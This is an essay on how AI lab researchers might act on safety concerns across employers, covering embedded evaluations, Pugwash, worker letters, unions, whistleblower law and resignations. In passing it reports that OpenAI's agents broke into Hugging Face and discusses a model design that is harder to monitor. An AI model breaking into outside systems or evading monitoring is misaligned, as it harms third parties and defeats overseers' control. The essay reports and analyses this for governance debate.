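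OpenAI's November agreements give assessors access to source code, training data and monitoring systems as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and publication. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable.

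The agreement is stricter about conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. The publication rule gives some protection against mistakes and gossip, but the rule about unapproved employees is harder to justify. Someone who thinks managers are hiding a danger can't discuss it with the assessors until OpenAI knows about the contact, and after October's dismissals, many employees would hesitate to speak on those terms. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews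 with staff, which would solve this problem. OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Evaluators need rules because laboratories have good reason to distrust outsiders who might leak information or have a stake in the result. Apollo Research describes its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, but it won't accept payment that depends on its findings, or separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it. Apollo shows sensitive information to as few people as is practical and gives every new project the highest level of secrecy by default, so anyone who wants to share more widely has to justify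 it. This default suits findings about dangerous capabilities, but it works less well for a fault in a common safety method, because other laboratories remain exposed while the evaluator decides whether to share it.

None of this would have helped the three researchers much without a fair way of handling suspected breaches. A laboratory could name the channels staff may use, keep records of them, and appoint someone who can quickly say whether a document is safe to send. It could promise not to dismiss people for honest mistakes they report promptly. If it suspects something worse, it should put the accusation in writing and let the employee respond to someone outside her chain of command. Investigators may have to withhold a few details to protect a secret, but they can nearly always tell her which rule they think she broke.

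The rules should also let safety findings reach other laboratories. An evaluator who works at both A and B may discover that they rely on the same faulty method, but have to keep each company's results from the other. Her agreements with both companies could allow her to tell other laboratories that a method is unreliable, after giving the company where she learned this a short, fixed time to ask her to remove particular details. The researcher at A could then report the flaw to the evaluator, as her job allows, and B would hear about it without the researcher having to contact a competitor. C would hear about it only if it also had an evaluator and both governments allowed the evaluators to talk to each other.

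## Whether professionals on rival sides can act together

A safety researcher may believe she owes something to her colleagues at laboratory C, or to C's users, and still have no way to act on that belief. Her employer restricts whom she may talk to, and her government may forbid any contact with C. A duty to the profession or to humanity means little if the people who share it can't act together across employers and borders. Defenders of these wider duties often cite the physicists who kept meeting throughout the Cold War.

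### The Pugwash conferences

In July 1957, two years after the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one was Chinese. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and talked in private about fallout, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. Conferences followed almost every year, and participants told officials at home what they had learned.

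Nobody at these meetings could commit a government to an agreement, so any influence had to come from persuasion. Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) that this influence was considerable. He traced the idea of arms control to a small group of American scientists and strategists who thought that two enemies could both be safer if they limited certain weapons together. Members of the group took the idea into the Kennedy administration, and it reached Soviet scientists through Pugwash and other contacts. Adler thought experts had unusual influence here because no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had only theories to guide them. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), used Soviet archives and interviews to trace such ideas inside the Soviet government.

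The first test of their claims is the ban on nuclear testing. The main obstacle to a complete ban was that a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake from a distance. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded such inspections as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspections. That December Khrushchev offered Kennedy a few such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wouldn't accept fewer than seven inspections, and Khrushchev complained that private talks with Americans had led him to expect three would be enough.

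The treaty the two governments signed in August 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. The scientists had given the negotiators a serious proposal for verifying a ban on underground tests, but the governments reached agreement by leaving those tests out. There are also other good explanations for the treaty: voters were alarmed about fallout in milk, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and both wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb.

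The evidence is better for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited each side to two missile defence sites. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with missile defence, and when American officials proposed limits in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin angrily replied that defence was moral. American scientists had been telling Soviet colleagues since a Pugwash conference in 1964 that defences would only provoke the other side to build more missiles, and a smaller Soviet-American study group continued the argument. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted limits, and Adler and Evangelista both give the scientists part of the credit.

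Sceptics can point out that the defences worked badly, cost a great deal and faced missiles that would soon carry several warheads each. The Soviet Union also wanted to stop an American system that the Senate had only narrowly approved. Soviet experts could reach the same conclusion on their own. In 1967 Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and did not attend Pugwash, asked the party for permission to publish an article supporting a moratorium on missile defence, but it refused. The contacts probably helped Soviet scientists make the argument and may have brought the treaty forward, but it could have come about without them.

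Evangelista also explains why the influence came and went. The Soviet government was so centralised that foreign ideas rarely got in, but policy could change quickly once the leader listened to a scientist. His account fits the 1980s especially well. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, and his adviser Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist, arranged for an American environmental group to monitor the halt. In July 1986 American seismologists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, after the two governments had argued about inspection for nearly thirty years. The usual rival explanation for Gorbachev's restraint is that his economy was failing and the United States was rearming. Evangelista replies that Gorbachev could have responded to those pressures in several ways, and that scientists helped determine which he chose.

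Even this success was partial, because the United States went on testing and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The failure over biological weapons was much worse. Pugwash had held meetings on them since 1959, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, later a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the leadership to start the programme.

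### How freely Soviet scientists could speak

Soviet participants needed the approval of the Academy and the party to attend, and could lose the right to travel if they said the wrong thing. They seldom criticised their government in front of foreigners. Western colleagues assumed that some Soviet delegates reported to the KGB. In 1961 the staff of an American Senate subcommittee described the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda.

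A Soviet scientist who spoke for anyone other than his government could be rebuked and overruled. In July 1961 Andrei Sakharov warned Khrushchev that resuming nuclear tests would damage the prospects for disarmament. Khrushchev told him in front of his colleagues to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests resumed within weeks.

Pugwash could work even if its Soviet participants weren't independent. A loyal scientist could take an argument home and make it in private, where it might do more good than a public protest. Many American participants were close to their government too. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before they joined Kennedy's White House. A dissident could speak more honestly for humanity, but officials could ignore him, as they ignored Sakharov.

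The Pugwash participants mostly tried to persuade their own governments that the two sides' interests overlapped. They could do this without giving up their duty to their country, so Pugwash is better evidence for the weak version of the duty to humanity than for the strong one. If the researcher at A met a colleague from C in the same way, she would have to assume that C's government would hear everything she said. That might not matter much if she only wanted C to repair its monitoring, but it would be a good reason not to describe A's models.

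### AI scientists and the two governments

AI scientists have tried to copy Pugwash. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023, when Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang brought together researchers from China and the West. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Geoffrey Hinton agreed on "red lines". For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, and none should help people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, participants asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

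The 2025 Singapore Consensus came from a larger meeting that April of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including Chinese academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They agreed on priorities for research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They also identified research that competitors could share because it would make everyone safer without giving anyone much of an advantage. Research that exposes a fault in a common monitoring method would be an example. But the participants didn't promise to share what they found.

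Some of the Chinese participants are close to their government, as the Soviet scientists at Pugwash were. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who helped lead the work in Singapore, has chaired an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI. That role probably limits what he can say in public and makes it more likely that officials will hear about the discussions.

The Chinese and American governments have since begun their own talks on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place during trade talks in September 2026. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired it. Later that month, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.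 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The governments set the next round for 27 November.

Bessent said that the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly about a serious incident, and that he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 20 November he said that Trump and Xi had agreed at another meeting in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He insisted that this didn't affect the competition between the two countries.

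As of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments hadn't said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to agree on which ones to report to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

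The channel is of limited use in the shared flaw case because the flaw hasn't caused an incident yet. The exchange of testing practices suits the case better, but only if the American government knows about the flaw and wants C to know. Officials run both the channel and the exchange, so the researcher's role is to persuade her own government, much as the Pugwash scientists had to persuade theirs.

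### The Pacing the Frontier letter

Staff of rival laboratories in the same country can act together more easily, and they have signed several joint statements, though none obliged the signatories to do anything. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined leading scientists in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). A year later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The monitorability paper followed in 2025 and the letter about military uses of AI in early 2026.

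The largest joint statement by AI laboratory staff is Pacing the Frontier, published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The full text appears in thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warned that AI research might soon become largely automated, and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They thought society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on technical tools and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

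The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development later, as thezvi points out, so people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could sign the same text. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* wrongly described the text as a request to slow development.

The copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory. According to a rough count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn workforce figures, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Elon Musk's AI company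 was absent from the list.

OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic said it supported the petition. Meta declined to comment, and Google hadn't responded by the time Gold published her report.

It is hard to tell how much the letter shows about ordinary employees. The signatories at Anthropic were supporting a position their chief executive had publicly taken, so signing carried little risk and might even have pleased their managers. But nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, so some may have feared consequences even though both main employers supported the letter.

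John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thought that the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge matters on Davis's theory because an engineer can refuse more safely if she knows that most others would refuse too. Each signatory could learn from the letter that more than a thousand people in the field shared her worry, but not what any of them would refuse to do.

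### What followed the letter

Amodei's September essay on pacing moved the discussion from tools to an actual slowdown, and the heads of several rivals agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to give customers less progress for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination.

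The letter is probably a weak basis for an antitrust claim, because American antitrust law generally doesn't forbid competitors to petition the government together. An agreement between companies to slow down is riskier, and existing protections for joint research would cover it only in part, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Antitrust specialists disagree about how serious the legal risk is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a former Justice Department official argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a campaign group, thinks the companies should have talked about developing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a by-product.

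The government was unsympathetic to the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no exemption just to talk.

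The plan also looked partisan from Beijing. Amodei had written that he wanted to widen America's lead, and China Daily answered that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). The signatories of the July letter had asked for an international effort. Two months later the American and Chinese governments had a dialogue, but there is no evidence that the letter led to it.

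### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Some employees concluded that letters weren't enough. After the July break-in, staff of rival laboratories discussed the danger in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked employees who stayed in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage.

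Professionals have leverage over their employers. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He was back within days. But that threat was unusually easy to make, since Microsoft had promised them jobs and many of them owned shares that might have lost much of their value. It also took less courage to defend their chief executive than it would have taken to defy him.

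### Two unions and one design

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that employees who care about safety should organise. They wouldn't need a majority vote or official recognition. Two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough, because American law protects "concerted activity" by two or more workers. Such a group could press a company to admit evaluators by a fixed date, or it could challenge unfair dismissals. His examples include OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, though he is more confident that the accusations against them were false than the public evidence allows.

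In one of his hypothetical examples, OpenAI's managers order its researchers to build a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can reason more without writing anything down. The researchers object that it would be harder to monitor. The managers reply that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The OpenAI union then asks the Anthropic union whether its members would strike if Anthropic tried. If they say yes, both unions refuse to build one, and neither company has to fear that the other will overtake it.

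A deal between the two unions would solve part of the problem that loyal researchers face when they decide whether to share a finding. Each side would get some assurance about the other, and a company would struggle to hide a breach from the employees it needed to carry it out. But members who told the other union what their own company had begun to build could be revealing a trade secret, and might lose their jobs for it. Alexander also accepts that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. He hopes the deal would give the rest of the industry, or governments, something to start from.

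### Whether the law would protect them

Alexander is right that the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together without a formal union, but it doesn't cover supervisors or managers. Many of the best-known signatories of the July letter run teams or whole departments, so their companies could dismiss them for joining such action.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for their own "mutual aid or protection", but not necessarily those who act for the public. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board held that the Act didn't protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home to a state hotline, because they had acted for the patients and not to improve their own working conditions. A safety researcher who refuses, for the public's sake, to build an unreadable model is in much the same position. Alexander suggests starting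 with issues that also affect jobs, such as the automation of research. This is sensible legal advice, but it gives employees a reason to describe a duty to the public as a complaint about their own careers.

Legal protection also depends on the form of the refusal. American law generally doesn't protect a partial strike, in which employees refuse one task but continue the rest of their work for pay. OpenAI's researchers would therefore be safer stopping work altogether than declining to build one model. If they did strike lawfully over working conditions, the company could hire permanent replacements. It couldn't simply dismiss the strikers afterwards, as Alexander suggests in a footnote, because they would normally have a right to return as jobs opened up. He relies less on the law than on the difficulty of replacing dozens of a laboratory's best researchers. That argument probably holds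 for a few famous people, but much less for a junior engineer whose visa depends on her job.

Competition law is the larger obstacle to the deal between the unions. American unions have a broad antitrust exemption, but they can lose it if they join with businesses to restrain trade. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against a New York electricians' union that had combined with local manufacturers and contractors to shut out other firms' equipment. Alexander presents organising partly as a way for employees to make deals that their executives can't. If the executives privately encouraged such a deal, it would look like an agreement between the companies. He admits in a footnote that his example "may straddle the border of legality", but he would welcome such cases, partly because AI might transform the world before the courts finished with them. The employees would bear the legal risk, so he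 should give their position more weight.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The nearest real attempt at joint action is at Google DeepMind in London. In May 2026 staff asked the company to recognise two unions, after Google agreed to let the American defence department use its models for "any lawful government purpose". A 600-signature petition against the contract had failed, although a staff protest in 2018 had helped end Google's work on Project Maven (Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*). Talks about voluntary recognition went badly, and on 12 November the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)). Google DeepMind says it has acted in good faith throughout.

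The organisers want a collective agreement that would let staff refuse, on ethical grounds, to work on certain projects, such as technology for killing people without human control. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company argues that it would have to negotiate only about matters such as hours and holiday pay. It has a point, because when a British union wins recognition through the official procedure, the law obliges the employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless it agrees to more. The union could still ask for a right of refusal, and managers afraid of losing scarce researchers might grant it.

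Even if they did, the agreement would bind only one company, and other laboratories could take the contracts, as Amazon and Microsoft did after Project Maven. A joint refusal would be harder to extend to laboratory C if C were in China, where the law allows only unions that belong to a federation under Communist Party control. C's researchers couldn't openly promise to reject a design that their government wanted. They could still act on a warning about a faulty monitoring method, because repairing their own laboratory's system wouldn't require them to defy anyone.

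## Staying, speaking out or leaving

A researcher who can't find enough colleagues to act with has to decide alone. She can keep working and argue inside the company, tell outsiders what she knows, resign quietly as Rotblat did, or resign and say why. In the shared flaw case, she worried about one faulty method that laboratory A could repair. Suppose instead that she thinks A's whole course is too dangerous, because it is trying to build AI systems that design their own successors and nobody knows how to control such systems. A has broken no law, and its managers follow their own safety policy.

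### De George's conditions

The American philosopher Richard De George gave the best-known theory of whistleblowing in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), an essay about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. On his theory, an employee may go public if:

- her company's product or policy will do people serious and considerable harm;
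- she has told her superiors about it; and
- she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board, without result.

She has a duty to go public only if, in addition:

- she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right; and
- she has good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

De George set stricter conditions for a duty to blow the whistle than for permission to do so, because whistleblowers usually suffer for speaking out and he didn't think morality required engineers to be heroes.

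Telling her superiors may be pointless for the researcher, because they may already agree with her about the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.) De George's procedure works best when managers don't know about a danger or don't care. Many managers at frontier laboratories know and care, but think that things would get worse if only their own laboratory stopped.

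The researcher would also struggle to document her case. An engineer at Ford could produce a crash test, but she mostly has a forecast, and other experts make different ones. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. But she may not need to prove that a disaster will happen, because an impartial observer might accept the 5% estimate and still conclude that a private company shouldn't take such a risk. On that reading she is permitted to speak out, and whether she is obliged to depends on how likely speaking out is to change anything.

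Complaining internally first also makes it harder to stay anonymous. If a story later appears in the press, the company will suspect whoever raised the subject. Astral Codex Ten adds that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, assuming that someone agonising over it will have read it many times.

### Davis on complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected to theories like De George's, partly because whistleblowers often fail to prevent harm. After the seven Challenger astronauts died, Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had argued against the launch, told a presidential commission what had happened. Most people think he was right to testify, though it was too late to prevent the harm.

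Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. An employee must reveal what she learned through her work if she joined the organisation voluntarily, it is engaged in a serious moral wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Her beliefs about the wrong and her contribution must be justified and true. If Boisjoly had kept quiet, his work would have helped Thiokol give a misleading account of the decision.

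Davis's theory requires a moral wrong rather than a legal one, so it doesn't matter that A has broken no rule. The researcher doesn't need to expect success, but she does need to be right that A's course is seriously wrong, which her managers deny.

It is also hard to say whether safety research contributes to an employer's wrongdoing. An army doctor in an unjust war relieves suffering and sends some of her patients back to the front. Similarly, a safety researcher may prevent accidents and also make models easier to sell. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers, which began partly as safety research, helped turn them into popular products. Someone who trains the models has a much weaker case for denying that she contributes.

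Davis's theory requires a person to speak out, but doing so may not end her complicity here. A researcher who tells a newspaper that A is risking everyone's lives, then goes back to training its next model, is still helping. When the wrong is the company's overall course, the theory's reasoning supports changing jobs at least as strongly as it supports going public.

### What the law protects

If she reports her concern without resigning, her legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

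California's main law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids laboratories to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself, and can take either kind of report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

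New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and leaves whistleblower protection to the state's general labour law. That law protects employees, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. It also protects those who refuse to take part in such a practice.

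The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An employee can report to her company or directly to the authorities. She can go to the press if they fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, she could try to argue that a reckless course is a breach. But a European court could do little for someone whom A dismissed in California.

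Federal whistleblower protections written for AI workers have been proposed but not enacted. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover AI workers across the United States, whatever their job. It would protect workers who report that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law.

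None of these American measures would clearly protect a researcher who went to a newspaper or to laboratory B. The word "specific" is another problem for her, since a court might not apply it to a one in ten chance of disaster within the next decade.

She also needs to report to somebody who can act. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. According to Wiblin, the draft would let the federal government halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a particular court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also stop states from requiring laboratories to publish safety plans or report incidents, which would leave employees in California with few breaches of SB 53 to report. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides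 state law. Wiblin sympathises with the company's reluctance to give a hostile administration more discretion, but he thinks states should keep the power to stop a dangerous project.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

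Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* has the fullest published text of Coxon's posts, in Turkish translation. Coxon called it an arrogant gamble to accept the race and enter its last stage, and said that nobody should launch such a gamble from a private company's Slack. He thought only extraordinary confidence that no better course was available could justify it. He was hopeful about agreements among American laboratories, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, and thought that doing so might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

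According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, the researcher didn't tell everyone else to resign. He asked those still in the laboratories whether they should keep their heads down because it was all happening anyway, or use the moment to "call for different conditions".

Coxon's situation is close to the case in which no one has broken a rule. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but worried about what mounting pressure would make it do, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He had worked there for only four months, so he can say more about the atmosphere than about how the company behaves over time. But he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in talking up Anthropic's value.

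Two senior colleagues who stayed supported parts of what he had said. Hubinger gave his own estimate and wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

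### Bengio's letter

On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admits that he spent years playing down the danger because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

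He accepts that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that the United States must build self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it can be trusted to build it first. In his view, neither country and none of the companies is ready to build such systems safely.

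Bengio also offers people another place to work. He runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, but that doesn't weaken his argument. A safety researcher who leaves for LawZero loses much less of her usefulness than one who leaves with no job to go to.

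### "Against SURA"

Scott Alexander thought such calls had gone too far. In "Against SURA", he named the position "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". By his definition, its supporters want companies that take alignment seriously to stop regardless of what their rivals do. They want employees who take it seriously to quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. They also want countries to restrict AI without waiting for others.

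Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen and that a good part of humanity's chance of surviving depends on the fallback, Plan C. In that plan, as *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) describes it, the careful companies build as large a lead as they can, pause together when AI is about to become really dangerous, put everything into making one system safe, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. If the employees who care most about alignment leave, the careful companies become less careful and may lose their lead. Alexander therefore thinks SURA gives up much of the fallback to improve the odds of a pause, and he doubts that it improves those odds.

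Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replied on 2 November that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. Like Alexander, he prefers a global pause, and he accepts that much of the hope may lie in the fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. He concedes that Plan C would suffer if everyone who cared about safety left, but he thinks that a few more departures could help or harm it, and that they strengthen the case for a pause. He also denies that people who worry about AI have a consensus in favour of SURA.

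Geoffrey Irving objected the next day, in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company announces that it has stopped training more capable models, moves the staff who did that work to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. An employee could make a similar offer by declining capabilities work while remaining available for safety work, or by telling her managers what would make her stay. Alexander later discussed employees' options on Astral Codex Ten and noted that people who mean to quit can first threaten to.

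### When staying does more good

Part of this dispute is about what would happen to the researcher's job if she left. Suppose her safety work at A lowers the chance of a disaster by 6 in 10,000 but also lets A release models sooner, which raises it by 2 in 10,000, for a net reduction of 4. If she leaves, A hires somebody less experienced, whose work lowers the chance by 4 and raises it by 2, for a net reduction of 2. The chance of a disaster is therefore only 2 in 10,000 lower if she stays than if she leaves.

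Now suppose that in an outside job she would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.5 per 10,000, and that publicly explaining her resignation might lead to a new policy that lowers it by 100 per 10,000. The table shows the total reduction, also per 10,000.

| Chance that her resignation brings about the policy | If she stays | If she leaves and says why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4 | 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 |
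| 2% | 4 | 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 |

She does more good by staying unless the chance is above 1.5%. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within half a percentage point, so she shouldn't put much trust in a close result. If A doesn't fill her post, the loss from leaving rises from 2 to 4, and the chance has to reach 3.5% before she should go.

The calculation is different for a capabilities researcher. If her work raises the chance of a disaster by 5 and her less able replacement would raise it by 4, her leaving lowers it by 1, even if she says nothing. She could justify staying only if her replacement would do more harm, perhaps by ignoring odd results she would report, or if she could do something useful from inside, such as influencing her managers. People in her position have an obvious motive to believe that they meet one of these conditions.

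### Whether departures change policy

Alexander and thezvi would put very different numbers in the first column. Thezvi thinks it is obvious that resigning and raising the alarm works. Wiblin thinks public criticism has achieved a lot for the effort people have put into it. He argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people.

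People who spoke out or left have had some clear successes, though on smaller questions than the speed of the race. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought he would lose his shares. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from them. Anthropic later said, in a statement that appears in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, that it was removing similar promises of silence from its standard severance agreements and had never made anyone's vested shares depend on them. But both leaders of OpenAI's main team for aligning future systems left in the same month as the press reports, and OpenAI dissolved the team and kept building more capable models.

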